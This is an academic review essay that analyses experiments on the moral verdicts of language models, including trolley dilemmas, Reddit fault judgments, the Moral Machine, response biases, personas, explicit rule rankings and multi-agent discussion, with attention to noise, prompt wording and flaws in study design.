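A count of yes answers treats "no" and "I can't answer that" as the same result. Himmelreich argues that they are very different, since only "no" is a verdict, possibly a deontological one. In the original wording of the switch case, 21% of GPT-4o's responses were short refusals and another 48% discussed the dilemma without choosing, so 69% gave no clear answer. He attributes this to safety training, which may lead a model to treat "Should I...?" as a request for advice about a killing. The footbridge table has the same problem. o3-mini's 2% in the first column does not show a firm rejection of utilitarianism, because 86% of its responses were refusals. When the prompt described the case, the refusals disappeared and the model mostly endorsed pushing.

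Himmelreich gives two reasons to doubt that GPT-4o's refusals express a moral position, such as the perhaps sensible view that a chatbot should not tell strangers whether to kill. GPT-4o often opened with a refusal and then discussed the dilemma at length, which does not fit a principled objection to the subject. Its refusal rate also changed within days. On 5 March, 30% of its answers to the original switch prompt were yes and 49% were refusals or unclear. Nine days later, the same prompt and model version produced 14% yes and 69% refusals or unclear answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the rate had hardly changed across the four quarters of the first session.

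Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model. He could not check because he had not recorded the identifier that OpenAI returns with each response to reveal such changes. If he is right, experiments on a commercial model measure the whole service, and the verdicts can shift without any change to the model's weights.

Refusals do not explain all of GPT-4o's behaviour. It gave 14 clear yes answers and 17 clear no answers to the original switch prompt. If the refusals had hidden a utilitarian leaning, most of these answers should have been yes. Himmelreich also tried the wording "Should you pull the lever?", which he reports only in his supplement. GPT-4o then stopped refusing, but 59% of its answers were no. The phrase "Should I" cannot explain the refusals by itself, because the full description of the case kept that phrase and still got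 100% yes answers. The described and impersonal prompts, as listed in the supplement, also omit the request for the number of deaths, which could have affected the answers. The experiment shows convincingly that GPT-4o's verdict depends on the prompt, but it doesn't isolate the feature responsible.

The agreement between the four models does not show that they weighed the lives at stake. Himmelreich describes a utilitarian "default" rather than a turn, and notes that a default may not respond to the features of a case at all. His data do not show whether the models have a stable disposition or only reproduce a familiar answer. The four models also came from one company, and he let them answer only yes or no.

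### Everyday disputes and the noise floor

Less familiar cases reduce the risk that a model is repeating a textbook answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were "the asshole". GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged the original posts and edited versions of them, producing 129,156 judgments of the edited versions. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

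Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the edits. Surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the whole story. Persuasion edits added a remark that might sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict.

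Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, persuasion edits 10.8% and point-of-view edits 24.3%. These figures should be compared with the noise floor, which is how often a model's verdict changes when it judges the same text repeatedly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this by giving each model every original post three times. GPT-4.1's verdicts varied in 3.9% of cases and DeepSeek's in 13.4%, with an average of 8.3% across the four models.

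For 100 dilemmas and an average model, the results would look like this:

- After three readings of each unchanged post, the model has contradicted itself on about 8 of them.
- After a surface edit to each post, 7 or 8 verdicts differ from the model's majority verdict on the original.
- After a retelling of each post, about 24 verdicts differ.

A researcher who skipped the first step would attribute all 7 or 8 changes to the surface edits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these changes fall within the noise, but they measure noise and flips somewhat differently. Their noise figure of 8.3 counts every dilemma on which one of three answers to the unchanged text differed, whereas a flip is a single new answer that differs from the majority. When three answers split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two single answers to the same text would differ on about 5.5 dilemmas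 (8.3 × 2/3). A majority of three is more stable than a single answer, so a fourth answer to the unchanged text would contradict the majority on fewer dilemmas, roughly 3 to 5.5.

After this correction, surface edits account for perhaps 2 to 5 changed verdicts in 100 and retelling for about 19 to 22. The effect of surface edits is small but probably real, at least for GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts after surface edits but only 3.9% when the posts were unchanged. DeepSeek's 8.2% could be entirely noise. The effect of retelling is far too large for noise to explain in any of the four models.

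### Whether a new narrator leaves the facts alone

There are reasons to doubt that the retold stories contained exactly the same moral facts, which makes the 24.3% weaker evidence of instability. One version of the point-of-view edits turned the poster into "the main person" of a third-person account, and 27.3% of verdicts changed. The other kept the first-person narrator and removed only the forum's vocabulary, ending with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and 21.3% of verdicts changed. Most of the instability therefore appeared without any change of narrator.

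The answer labels changed as well. For the original posts, the models chose between the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole". For the retold versions, they chose between labels such as "At fault" and "Not at fault". Being at fault is different from being an asshole, so some of the flips could be correct answers to a new question. For example, someone who forgets a friend's birthday during a family emergency may be at fault without being an asshole, and someone who demands repayment of a tiny debt from a grieving friend may be within their rights and still behave like one.

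Retelling a first-person dilemma in the third person can also alter the evidence. A first-person narrator is an interested party, and a sensible reader allows for what the narrator may have left out. The third-person version presents the same claims as established fact, so a different judgment could be reasonable. The retelling also made small changes to the content. In one example that made at least three of the four models change their verdict, "my ex" became "their partner" in a dispute over a gaming chair the ex had given the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that such rewriting can subtly affect how much agency, intention or social distance a story implies.

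Still, these grounds alone would hardly justify changing one in four verdicts. The events and relationships were almost always the same, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice would not expect the answer to depend on whether the story sounds like a forum post. The figure is best understood as the combined effect of new phrasing, new labels and a new narrator, and only part of it reflects a failure to recognize the same conflict.

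### Ambiguous cases

Verdicts changed most often where the model had no settled answer to begin with. For 200 dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model answer the same text fifteen times and measured the spread of its verdicts with normalized entropy:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in category k, and K is the number of categories (five). NE is 0 if all fifteen answers agree and 1 if they spread evenly over the five categories. Twelve answers for one verdict and three for another give an NE of about 0.31. In the paper's statistical model, the chance that an edit changes the verdict rises from 15–25% at an NE of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4, depending on the language model. The correlation between NE and verdict changes ran from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, although the paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71.

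The rate of change also varied with the original verdict. Judgments that the other party was at fault changed in 8.9% of cases, while judgments that no one was at fault changed in 54.0%. Another passage in the paper gives 30.2% for the no-fault judgments, so the finding that they changed more often is more reliable than the exact percentages.

One fragile post came from a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure, and she felt judged. Three of the four models initially blamed no one. The researchers then replaced his closing question, whether he was the asshole, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now blamed him, and Claude called him paternalistic. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, while a report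 that other people had criticized the narrator raised it by 4.3.

It is debatable whether these models made a mistake. Nothing about the tea had changed, but a man who asks whether he was wrong shows more openness to his girlfriend's complaint than one who insists he was right, and a human judge might take this into account. The result shows that a single sentence can change the verdict in a close case, as one would expect if the model was weighing nearly balanced considerations.

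### The format of the task

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions while leaving the posts unedited. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5% (39% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude). Samway and colleagues likewise found that models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned before choosing.

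The data support the researchers' conclusion that task format affects verdicts more than any edit to the story, but less clearly than they suggest. To save money, they tested formats on a smaller sample with equal numbers of posts in four blame categories, based on GPT-4.1's verdicts. In the full collection, 55.6% of original verdicts blamed the other party, and these are the most stable verdicts. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of fragile cases, and its flip rates would be higher even if format mattered no more than phrasing.

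A more radical change removed the instructions and sent the models only the post. The models then mostly offered support and practical advice. A classifying model found no verdict in 21.0% of the responses, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. In total, 55% of verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt. Part of that figure reflects classification errors, because two human raters agreed with the classifier's choice among the five categories on only 48% and 56% of a small sample. They agreed much more closely on the simpler question of whether a response blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is more trustworthy than the 55% figure.

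This finding complicates any survey of default verdicts, because a model that assigns blame when asked to pick a label but offers comfort when asked nothing in particular has two defaults. Most people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot will get comfort, whereas nearly all research on moral reasoning style measures what models say when asked for a label.

Extended reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured formats for 69.2% of posts with its reasoning mode on and 67.8% with it off. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so for 61.3%, and V3, the model it was built from, for 58.6%. Himmelreich's conclusion that reasoning makes answers more robust therefore seems to hold for the switch case, where the reasoning models he tested hardly varied, but it does not hold for his footbridge results or for everyday disputes.

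### Answer labels in the Moral Machine

Some apparent moral preferences turn out to be preferences for a label. The Moral Machine is a large online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave the task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. He reported that the models, like people, broadly preferred to save more lives and to save humans over pets, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 deviated in other respects.

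Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced his result for a small Llama 2 model and then found a flaw in the design. Each question offered a "Case 1" and a "Case 2", but the software that generated the scenarios distributed the groups unevenly between them. Choosing Case 1 counted as saving the larger group three times as often as choosing Case 2 did, and as saving pets over humans about three times as often. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore have appeared to value both greater numbers and pets.

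Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios and asked four open models about them in 16 formats. The formats swapped the order of the cases, replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", or made smaller changes, such as using a different separator between the instructions and the scenario. The small Llama 2 model did not give the same answer in all 16 formats for any scenario. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 for 12.6% of scenarios.

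That 12.6% is far above chance, since guessing between two options would produce 16 matching answers only about once in 33,000 scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer in about 21% of comparisons with the original format. If those changes had been spread randomly across scenarios, only about 2% of scenarios would have kept the same answer throughout. The model must have been much more consistent on some scenarios than on others, much like van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models.

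The pattern is clearer when the two groups differ in a single respect. For each such set of scenarios, Oh and Demberg compared Llama 3.1 70B's answer in the original format with its two answers in a changed format, one with case numbers and one with letters. They counted a flip unless all three answers agreed, so random guessing would give a flip rate of 75%.

| Difference between the groups | Average flip rate, Llama 3.1 70B |
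|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Number of lives | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Age | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

Much of the instability in the first two rows comes from one format, which printed the second label before the first. Its flip rates were 54% for species and 73% for number of lives. Without it, the averages would be about 10% and 14%.

Oh and Demberg conclude that current models are not capable of complex moral reasoning. To check whether the models could follow the instructions, they gave them choices in which one option killed people and the other spared everyone. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time when the options were labelled with case numbers and 94% when they were labelled with letters. The small Llama 2 model scored 90% with case numbers but 51% with letters, which is no better than guessing, so its answers to the harder dilemmas are not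 evidence of its values.

The larger model's results in the table can also be interpreted differently. A model that has no moral preference between saving women and saving men must still choose when the prompt demands it, so something irrelevant, perhaps the label or the position, will decide the answer. A 70% flip rate for gender is roughly what we would expect from an impartial model forced to choose. The flips on age are harder to explain this way, since many ethical views give some weight to the years a person has left, but they too may show that the model has no firm view. Neither result implies that its preferences about the number of lives are equally weak.

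### Omission bias and yes–no bias

The changes described so far mostly moved verdicts in several directions, but Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found two effects that consistently push them in one direction. Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that pitted self-interest against the greater good. When a better outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning a tendency to favour doing nothing even when acting would produce the better result.

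The researchers preregistered the second study, which repeated the finding. An earlier preprint, also titled *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives its human sample as 490. The study also found that most models tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, whatever "no" meant, although GPT-4o was an exception. People did not share this bias, and Cheung told 404 Media that it surprised her for that reason. A third study used more naturalistic dilemmas, and according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models again showed both biases while the human participants did not.

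Thomas, in *Fine Tuning LLMs for ‘Good’ Behavior*, gives the example of someone who hates their job, though it helps a lot of people. The dilemma can be worded as "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?" If a model answers no to the first question 90% of the time and no to the second 60% of the time, it will usually advise a user who asks the first to stay and a user in the same situation who asks the second to leave.

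Asking both questions lets a researcher separate the model's leaning from its bias. In this invented case, the model recommends staying 90% of the time with one wording and 40% with the other. If the bias toward "no" is equally strong in both, the average of 65% estimates the leaning toward staying, and half the gap, 25 percentage points, estimates the bias. A researcher who used only the first wording would report a strong commitment to the greater good, while one who used only the second would find the same model rather selfish.

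Testing for omission bias requires another comparison, because staying in the job both helps others and requires no action. The researcher could add a case where helping requires a change, such as leaving a pleasant job for an unpleasant but more useful one. A model biased toward inaction should choose to help less often in this case. Thomas reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act.

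These biases can make it hard to tell whether a model's answers reflect an ethical theory. In the footbridge case and many like it, answering "no", doing nothing and obeying the rule against killing are the same response. GPT-4o's near-unanimous refusal to endorse pushing could therefore reflect a rule against using people, or a preference for "no" or for inaction. Himmelreich did not try a footbridge prompt in which "no" meant pushing. Omission bias has some connection with deontological ethics, since many deontologists think doing harm is worse than allowing it, but the yes–no bias has no connection with any moral theory.

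The biases toward answering "no" and toward inaction that Cheung and colleagues report are average tendencies, and a sufficiently familiar or one-sided dilemma can outweigh them. All four models Himmelreich tested recommended pulling the lever when he described the switch case, although this required both a "yes" and an action. GPT-4o-mini, if anything, agreed too readily.

### What survives, and whether sensitivity is itself a trait

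In these experiments, rewording changes verdicts least when most considerations favour the same side. Larger models reliably choose to spare everyone when they can, mostly save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and keep blaming the other party in one-sided quarrels. In the switch case, o3 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models Himmelreich tested, gave the utilitarian verdict in at least 86% of their answers to every wording, including the negated question that reversed GPT-4o-mini's verdict. GPT-4o rejected pushing under all four of his footbridge prompts. Verdicts are less stable in the disputed cases that philosophers use to tell ethical theories apart, as o3's and o3-mini's were in the footbridge case. A claim that a model "is utilitarian" is mostly about these disputed cases, so it depends on the least stable evidence.

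Yet unstable verdicts can come from a stable tendency. If a model reliably answers "no", its advice will predictably reverse when the question is reversed. PsyPost reports that Cheung and colleagues found the two biases across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma. Such a regularity meets the usual conditions for a disposition, since it appears across many prompts and is unlikely to be an accident of one wording. A fourth study by the same researchers suggests that the biases come from post-training.

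Omission bias is plausibly part of the model's moral reasoning style, because it concerns what the model recommends and corresponds to a recognizable moral view. The tendency to answer "no" is a verbal habit that distorts measurements of that style without being part of it, though either tendency can affect the advice a person receives.

Some sensitivities to wording are too irregular to count as traits. The small Llama 2 model favoured "Case 1" when the options had numbers and "(B)" when they had letters, so its bias did not carry over between formats. GPT-4o's drift over nine days had no apparent cause in the prompt. Researchers should therefore test a claim that some sensitivity is stable in the same way as a claim about utilitarianism, by estimating the bias on one set of dilemmas and using it to predict which verdicts will flip on a new set.

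## Experiments with instructions, personas and group discussion

A model's verdict on a dilemma should often change when the model is told to answer as a particular person or by a particular theory, but not when the dilemma is only reworded. Experiments with such instructions measure a model's steerability, and their results seem at first to conflict. On some moral questions, models give much the same answer across hundreds of personas, yet naming an ethical outlook in the prompt can change their verdicts substantially.

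### Two hundred random people

The main evidence of resistance comes from *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024), which tested seven models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered two questionnaires as 200 different personas, rating every question from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). A program built each persona by randomly picking attributes such as age, sex, income, religion, occupation, ethnic group and country. One persona was a divorced 33-year-old farm owner, born in Macao and living in Italy. The first questionnaire asked about personal values such as tradition and security. The second, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, covers the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, which the researchers label harm, fairness, ingroup (loyalty), authority and purity.

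To measure how little the answers varied, Lee and colleagues used an inertia index:

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6, where H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers that fall on option k, and log₂ 6 is about 2.58. The index is one minus the normalized entropy that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, so 1 means every answer falls on the same option. Suppose half of a model's personas choose 6, 40% choose 5, 5% choose 4 and 5% choose 3. Then H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 1.46, and I = 1 − 1.46 / 2.58 ≈ 0.43.

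The averages for harm and fairness were slightly higher than in this example. The last column of the table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of answers with and without a persona, which is 0 when the two are identical and increases the more they differ.

| Foundation | Inertia index | Answers on the two commonest options | Divergence from default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 91% | 0.29 |
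| Harm | 0.46 | 89% | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 66% | 0.48 |
| Purity | 0.17 | 62% | 0.43 |

In all seven models, results for harm and fairness differed from those for the other three foundations. Lee and colleagues conclude that some values are deeply embedded while others are more adaptable, and that prompts alone may not be enough to steer models on sensitive subjects.

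A model can have a high index without resisting the persona. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed in more than 90% of their answers that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Being a divorced farm owner gives no reason to answer differently, and 200 real people of equally varied backgrounds might also mostly agree. A model that imitated every persona perfectly could therefore score high on harm. To show resistance, the researchers would need to compare the spread of the models' answers with the spread among people of the same backgrounds.

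Lee and colleagues also repeated the experiment with three separate sets of 200 personas and found correlations of about 0.99 between the results. They take this as evidence that the bias lies in the models and not in the choice of personas, but any two large random samples from the same population give nearly the same averages, however much the individuals disagree. When they randomized the order of the questions for 60 personas, the score for harm, measured relative to the average rating, fell from +0.60 to +0.14, while fairness rose from −0.29 to +0.04. They consider the overall orientation stable because the two sets of results correlated at 0.77, but the order evidently had a considerable effect on the profile.

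Short personas did change the answers, sometimes by a lot, when an attribute implied a view. In a separate analysis of three models, one of which was not among the original seven, religion had a very large effect on how much a persona valued tradition, with average scores ranging from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox ones. The effect size was 1.42, meaning a typical difference of 1.42 standard deviations. Religion had a much smaller effect (0.32) on universalism, the value closest to harm and fairness, and the persona's sex had almost no effect on any value. Lee and colleagues warn that the models may just be reproducing a stereotype of Orthodox believers.

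### Fuller characters and newer models

Demographic attributes alone provide little detail about a character. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 100 written persona descriptions from earlier research to 15 newer models from six families (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama). Each model answered the 30 scored questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per persona and question, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

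This repetition let the researchers separate two kinds of variation that the inertia index mixes together. For persona p and question q, let μ be the average of the ten ratings and σ their standard deviation. The two measures are then:

Robustness R = 1 / (average of σ over all personas and questions)

Susceptibility S = average over questions of the standard deviation of μ across personas

If half the personas give a question an average rating of 2 and half give it 4, that question contributes 1 to S. The maximum is 2.5, when half the personas answer 0 and half answer 5. Robustness measures how consistently a model repeats its rating while playing the same persona, not how well it resists the persona. A model that fully adopted every persona and always repeated its ratings would therefore be both very robust and very susceptible. Across the 15 models, the two measures were almost uncorrelated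 (−0.03).

Susceptibility differed little between models, ranging from about 0.66 to 1.04 (for Gemini 2.5 Flash), so the standard deviation between personas was about a quarter to two-fifths of the possible maximum. Some characters moved the average profile in opposite directions. For example, one raised authority and purity, while another lowered almost every foundation. On this evidence, newer models do adapt their moral ratings to a persona with some content. Gemini and DeepSeek models were most susceptible on authority and purity, two of the foundations on which Lee and colleagues found the least inertia.

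Robustness varied about 33-fold, from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model. These scores correspond to average standard deviations of about 0.30 and 0.009 points. If one of ten ratings differs from the rest by a single point, the standard deviation is 0.32. Claude's score would result if this happened for about 3% of the persona–question pairs, and the lowest scores would result if it happened for nearly all of them, so even the least consistent models were fairly consistent. The size of the gap also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Costa and colleagues used a low temperature, 0.1. In the OpenAI models they tested at several temperatures, robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose, and the differences between models shrank.

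Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness, and the researchers infer that post-training determines robustness. They attribute susceptibility to pretraining because it showed no clear relation to family. Neither inference is secure. Companies differ in their pretraining data as well as their post-training, so either could cause differences between families. Family also accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and with only 15 models, the lack of statistical significance (p = 0.14) is weak evidence that family makes no difference.

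### Explicit rankings of moral rules

Researchers can also tell a model which moral rules to follow and in what order, rather than giving it a persona and leaving it to work out what the character would think. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) put 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models (4 to 26 billion weights), with and without an explicit ranking of rules. Besides trolley cases, the dilemmas included a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient to save five, an overcrowded lifeboat, and a laboratory evacuation that could save either a human or a robot.

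The researchers used two basic rankings, plus a version of each with an added rule about the agent's own survival. The utility ranking prioritizes minimizing harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots. For each kind of being, the dual-process ranking puts a ban on direct personal harm ahead of minimizing total harm. It is named after a psychological theory that moral judgment combines a quick aversion to direct harm with slower reasoning about outcomes. In the footbridge dilemma, the utility ranking requires pushing the man and the dual-process ranking forbids it.

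Singh and colleagues scored the answers with a weighted average:

M = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here mᵢ measures how well the model's answers comply with rule i, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rule's weight wᵢ is greater than the combined weights of all the rules below it. In the simplest version, three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so a model that always obeyed the top rule and always broke the other two would score 4/7, or about 0.57.

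Without a ranking in the prompt, nine of the ten models gave answers that scored highest under the dual-process ranking, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers scored highest under the utility ranking. Singh and colleagues call the majority pattern a deontological default, but they also warn that scores under different rankings are not comparable, partly because ordinary safety training makes some rules easier to satisfy than others. In the switch case, for example, a model that leaves the lever alone breaks the rule about minimizing harm, which is the only relevant rule in the utility ranking. Under the dual-process ranking, it should still get credit for not directly harming anyone, and so receive a higher score for the same answer. The comparison therefore favours the deontological label.

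The models' choices are better evidence. All ten models pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs of the switch case. On the footbridge, nine chose inaction in more than half of the runs, even with the utility ranking in the prompt. Compliance fell further when the ranking required throwing someone out of the lifeboat or killing the surgeon's healthy patient. The number of lives at stake and the instruction were the same in all these cases, so the models were responding to how the harm comes about. Himmelreich found the same pattern in GPT-4o, but his prompts did not tell the model to minimize deaths.

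Singh and colleagues measured steerability case by case. For each combination of a model, a dilemma and a ranking, they checked whether the model's leading answer was the best one under that ranking. They classed a case as correct by default if the model chose the best action both with and without the ranking, correctable if it did so only with the ranking, and uncorrectable if it chose a worse action both times. A model usually has cases of all three kinds.

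| Kind of case | Lowest share for any model | Highest share for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by default | 24.2% | 27.7% |
| Correctable | 47.0% (Command-R 7B) | 60.0% (Mistral Small 24B) |
| Uncorrectable | 14.0% (Mistral Small 24B) | 27.4% (Command-R 7B) |

By these figures, an instruction corrected about half of all answers, but the average score M rose by only 0.013 to 0.050 when the prompt included the ranking. The corrections suggest that most defaults are easy to override, but such a small rise in M is surprising if the leading answer improved in half of the cases. Some corrections may have affected only low-priority rules, which carry little weight. The instruction may also have made some correct answers wrong, which the classification has no category for. Some apparent corrections could also be ordinary variation between runs, because the leading answer came from one run at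 a temperature of zero, with the action labels in random order.

The uncorrectable cases need the same caution. Singh and colleagues interpret them as trained defaults that override the instruction, which fits the surgeon and lifeboat cases but not the example they print. Under a ranking that put humans above robots, Command-R 7B chose to push a maintenance worker off a burning building to save four prototype robots, and explained that this "prioritises human life over robot destruction". Safety training is unlikely to have taught it that choice. A more plausible explanation is that a small model lost track of the problem, and Command-R 7B had both the lowest average score and the most uncorrectable cases. Refusals also complicate the results, because the researchers counted each one as a choice to do nothing. GPT-OSS 20B refused 19% of all prompts and 29% of medical ones, while the other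 nine models refused less than 2.6%.

### Named ethical outlooks

Users are more likely to name a theory than to write out a ranking of rules. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) told 14 models that they were ethics experts guided by one of nine outlooks, such as utilitarianism or familial loyalty, and added a tenth condition with no named outlook. Each model answered "yes" (pull the lever) or "no" (leave it) in 27 cases from the online game *Absurd Trolley Problems*, then explained its answer. The researchers checked by hand whether the explanations supported the answers.

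| Outlook in the prompt | "Yes" answers | Answers that conflict with their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obedience to the law | 37% | 7% |
| Familial loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Changing a short phrase in the system prompt changed the rate of "yes" answers by up to 51 percentage points. Prompting for deontology, which should be utilitarianism's main opponent, lowered the rate by only three points from the default. That may be because the cases rarely set the two theories against each other. In some of them, pulling the lever sacrifices only the agent's life savings or the *Mona Lisa*, which a deontologist can accept to save five people. A deontologist can also turn the trolley in the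 ordinary switch case, as Thomson argued. The "yes" rate is therefore a poor measure of how utilitarian a model has become.

The mismatch between answers and explanations is more revealing. Under deontology, 14% of the 378 answers, or about 53, contradicted their explanations, compared with about 30 when the prompt named no outlook. Ding and colleagues explain that the models' reasons often stated a rule against harming innocent people, but their answers followed the consequences when the stakes were high. The prompt format may have encouraged this, because it asked for the answer first, so a model could give its default answer and then write an explanation that followed the requested theory. On this reading, instructions affect explanations more than answers. Similarly, Madur's models changed their framework labels more often than their verdicts when they switched to extended reasoning.

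Naming a moral outlook in the prompt sometimes changed answers that it should not have affected. Every model agreed to sacrifice itself for five people when the prompt named no outlook or named utilitarianism. Only 69% agreed under deontology, though a duty not to kill others does not forbid giving up one's own life. Under the familial loyalty prompt, 81% of answers favoured saving a best friend over five strangers, and acceptance of a bribe rose to 75%, compared with zero under most other prompts. Yet loyalty to one's family does not require favouring friends or taking bribes. The models seem to have treated the label as a description of a partial and rather self-interested person, and answered as such a person might.

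Lyu and colleagues built two advisers from GPT-4o, one with deontological principles and one with utilitarian principles, for people to consult about 20 dilemmas. They report that both advisers reliably answered in line with their principles in a validation study, but the figures are in a supplement. The effects on users also suggest that the advisers argued differently. In a study with 124 participants, those who talked to the deontological adviser scored higher on D, the deontological inclination from process dissociation, than they had a week earlier (0.60 compared with −0.23 on a standardized scale). Their U, the utilitarian inclination, did not change significantly. The utilitarian adviser raised U from −0.24 to 0.60 and left D almost unchanged.

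A model that was just more permissive or more cautious overall would be unlikely to produce two such selective shifts. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man off the footbridge in Himmelreich's tests, but it evidently can argue for sacrifices at length when a developer wants it to. However, the participants' scores show how persuasive the advisers were, not how often either one departed from its principles.

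### Discussion without an assigned theory

Models' moral verdicts can also change when the prompt doesn't ask for a different outlook. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model discuss a moral dilemma. The copies took turns for six rounds and tried to agree on how acceptable the action was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each then gave a final rating in private. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and five open models, and compared these final ratings with those of a single copy that considered the dilemma alone.

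Groups gave higher ratings than single copies in personal dilemmas, where someone must directly harm one person to help others. Pooled over the six models, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for groups. All six models showed the effect, though for GPT-4.1 it was statistically significant only in groups of three. Discussion made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch case. The effect was therefore strongest for the kind of harm that models in CORDA were least willing to endorse when instructed to.

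One published discussion suggests how the ratings rise. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. One copy began with a rating of 2, and the other replied with 3. They then moved to 4 and 5, and stayed at 5. Neither copy introduced new facts. Each praised the other's thoughtfulness, stressed that the parent was acting under coercion, and raised its rating. The rise looks as much like mutual agreement as utilitarian reasoning. Copies answering alone also gave only one answer each, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a partner from the effect of several more rounds of text.

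Further questionnaires did not establish what had changed. One set of dilemmas varied whether the better outcome required action or inaction and whether it broke a moral rule. Across all six models, groups were significantly more favourable only when acting produced the better outcome and broke no rule, and that result was marginal (p = 0.045). Omission dilemmas, in which doing nothing was best, showed no significant overall shift, although Llama 3.3 groups shifted toward the better outcome when inaction broke no rule. QwQ groups favoured the better outcome whether it came from action or inaction, and GPT-4.1 groups shifted only when a harmful action had the best consequences.

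Llama groups also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcome. A utilitarian should oppose those decisions, so part of the shift in that model may be a general rise in approval. On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, the results table shows that groups accepted instrumental harm more than single copies did in five of the six models, but mostly scored lower on impartial beneficence. The text instead reports an overall increase in impartial beneficence. Until someone resolves that discrepancy, it is safer to describe the groups as "more accepting of direct harm" than as "more utilitarian".

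### Whether an instruction has to contain a theory

The models that Lee and colleagues tested may have shifted little under demographic personas because those personas did not call for a moral theory, whereas the prompts that produced large shifts defined or named one.

This explanation is partly right. An occupation or a country of birth implies almost nothing about whether cruelty is wrong, so there is no reason for a model's answer to change. But an instruction can change a model's answers without containing a theory. Religion had a large effect on tradition scores, and the characters that Costa and colleagues used changed ratings on several foundations even though the prompts named no doctrine. The effect seems to depend on whether the prompt implies an answer to the question at hand. A demographic persona usually implies nothing about harm but something about tradition, which matches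 the pattern of high inertia on harm and low inertia on tradition.

The explanation fails more clearly where a prompt defined a theory but worked unevenly across dilemmas. CORDA's utility ranking states that minimizing human harm comes first, yet it worked less well on the footbridge than at the switch. So even when a prompt makes the required answer clear, models do not always give it, and they depart from it most when it means endorsing killing someone directly. The group discussions also count against the explanation, since they increased acceptance of this kind of harm without supplying any theory. Huang and colleagues likewise overturned many verdicts by arguing with the model about a particular case. Giving a model reasons may sometimes work better than giving it an order, though no experiment described here has compared the two on the same dilemmas.

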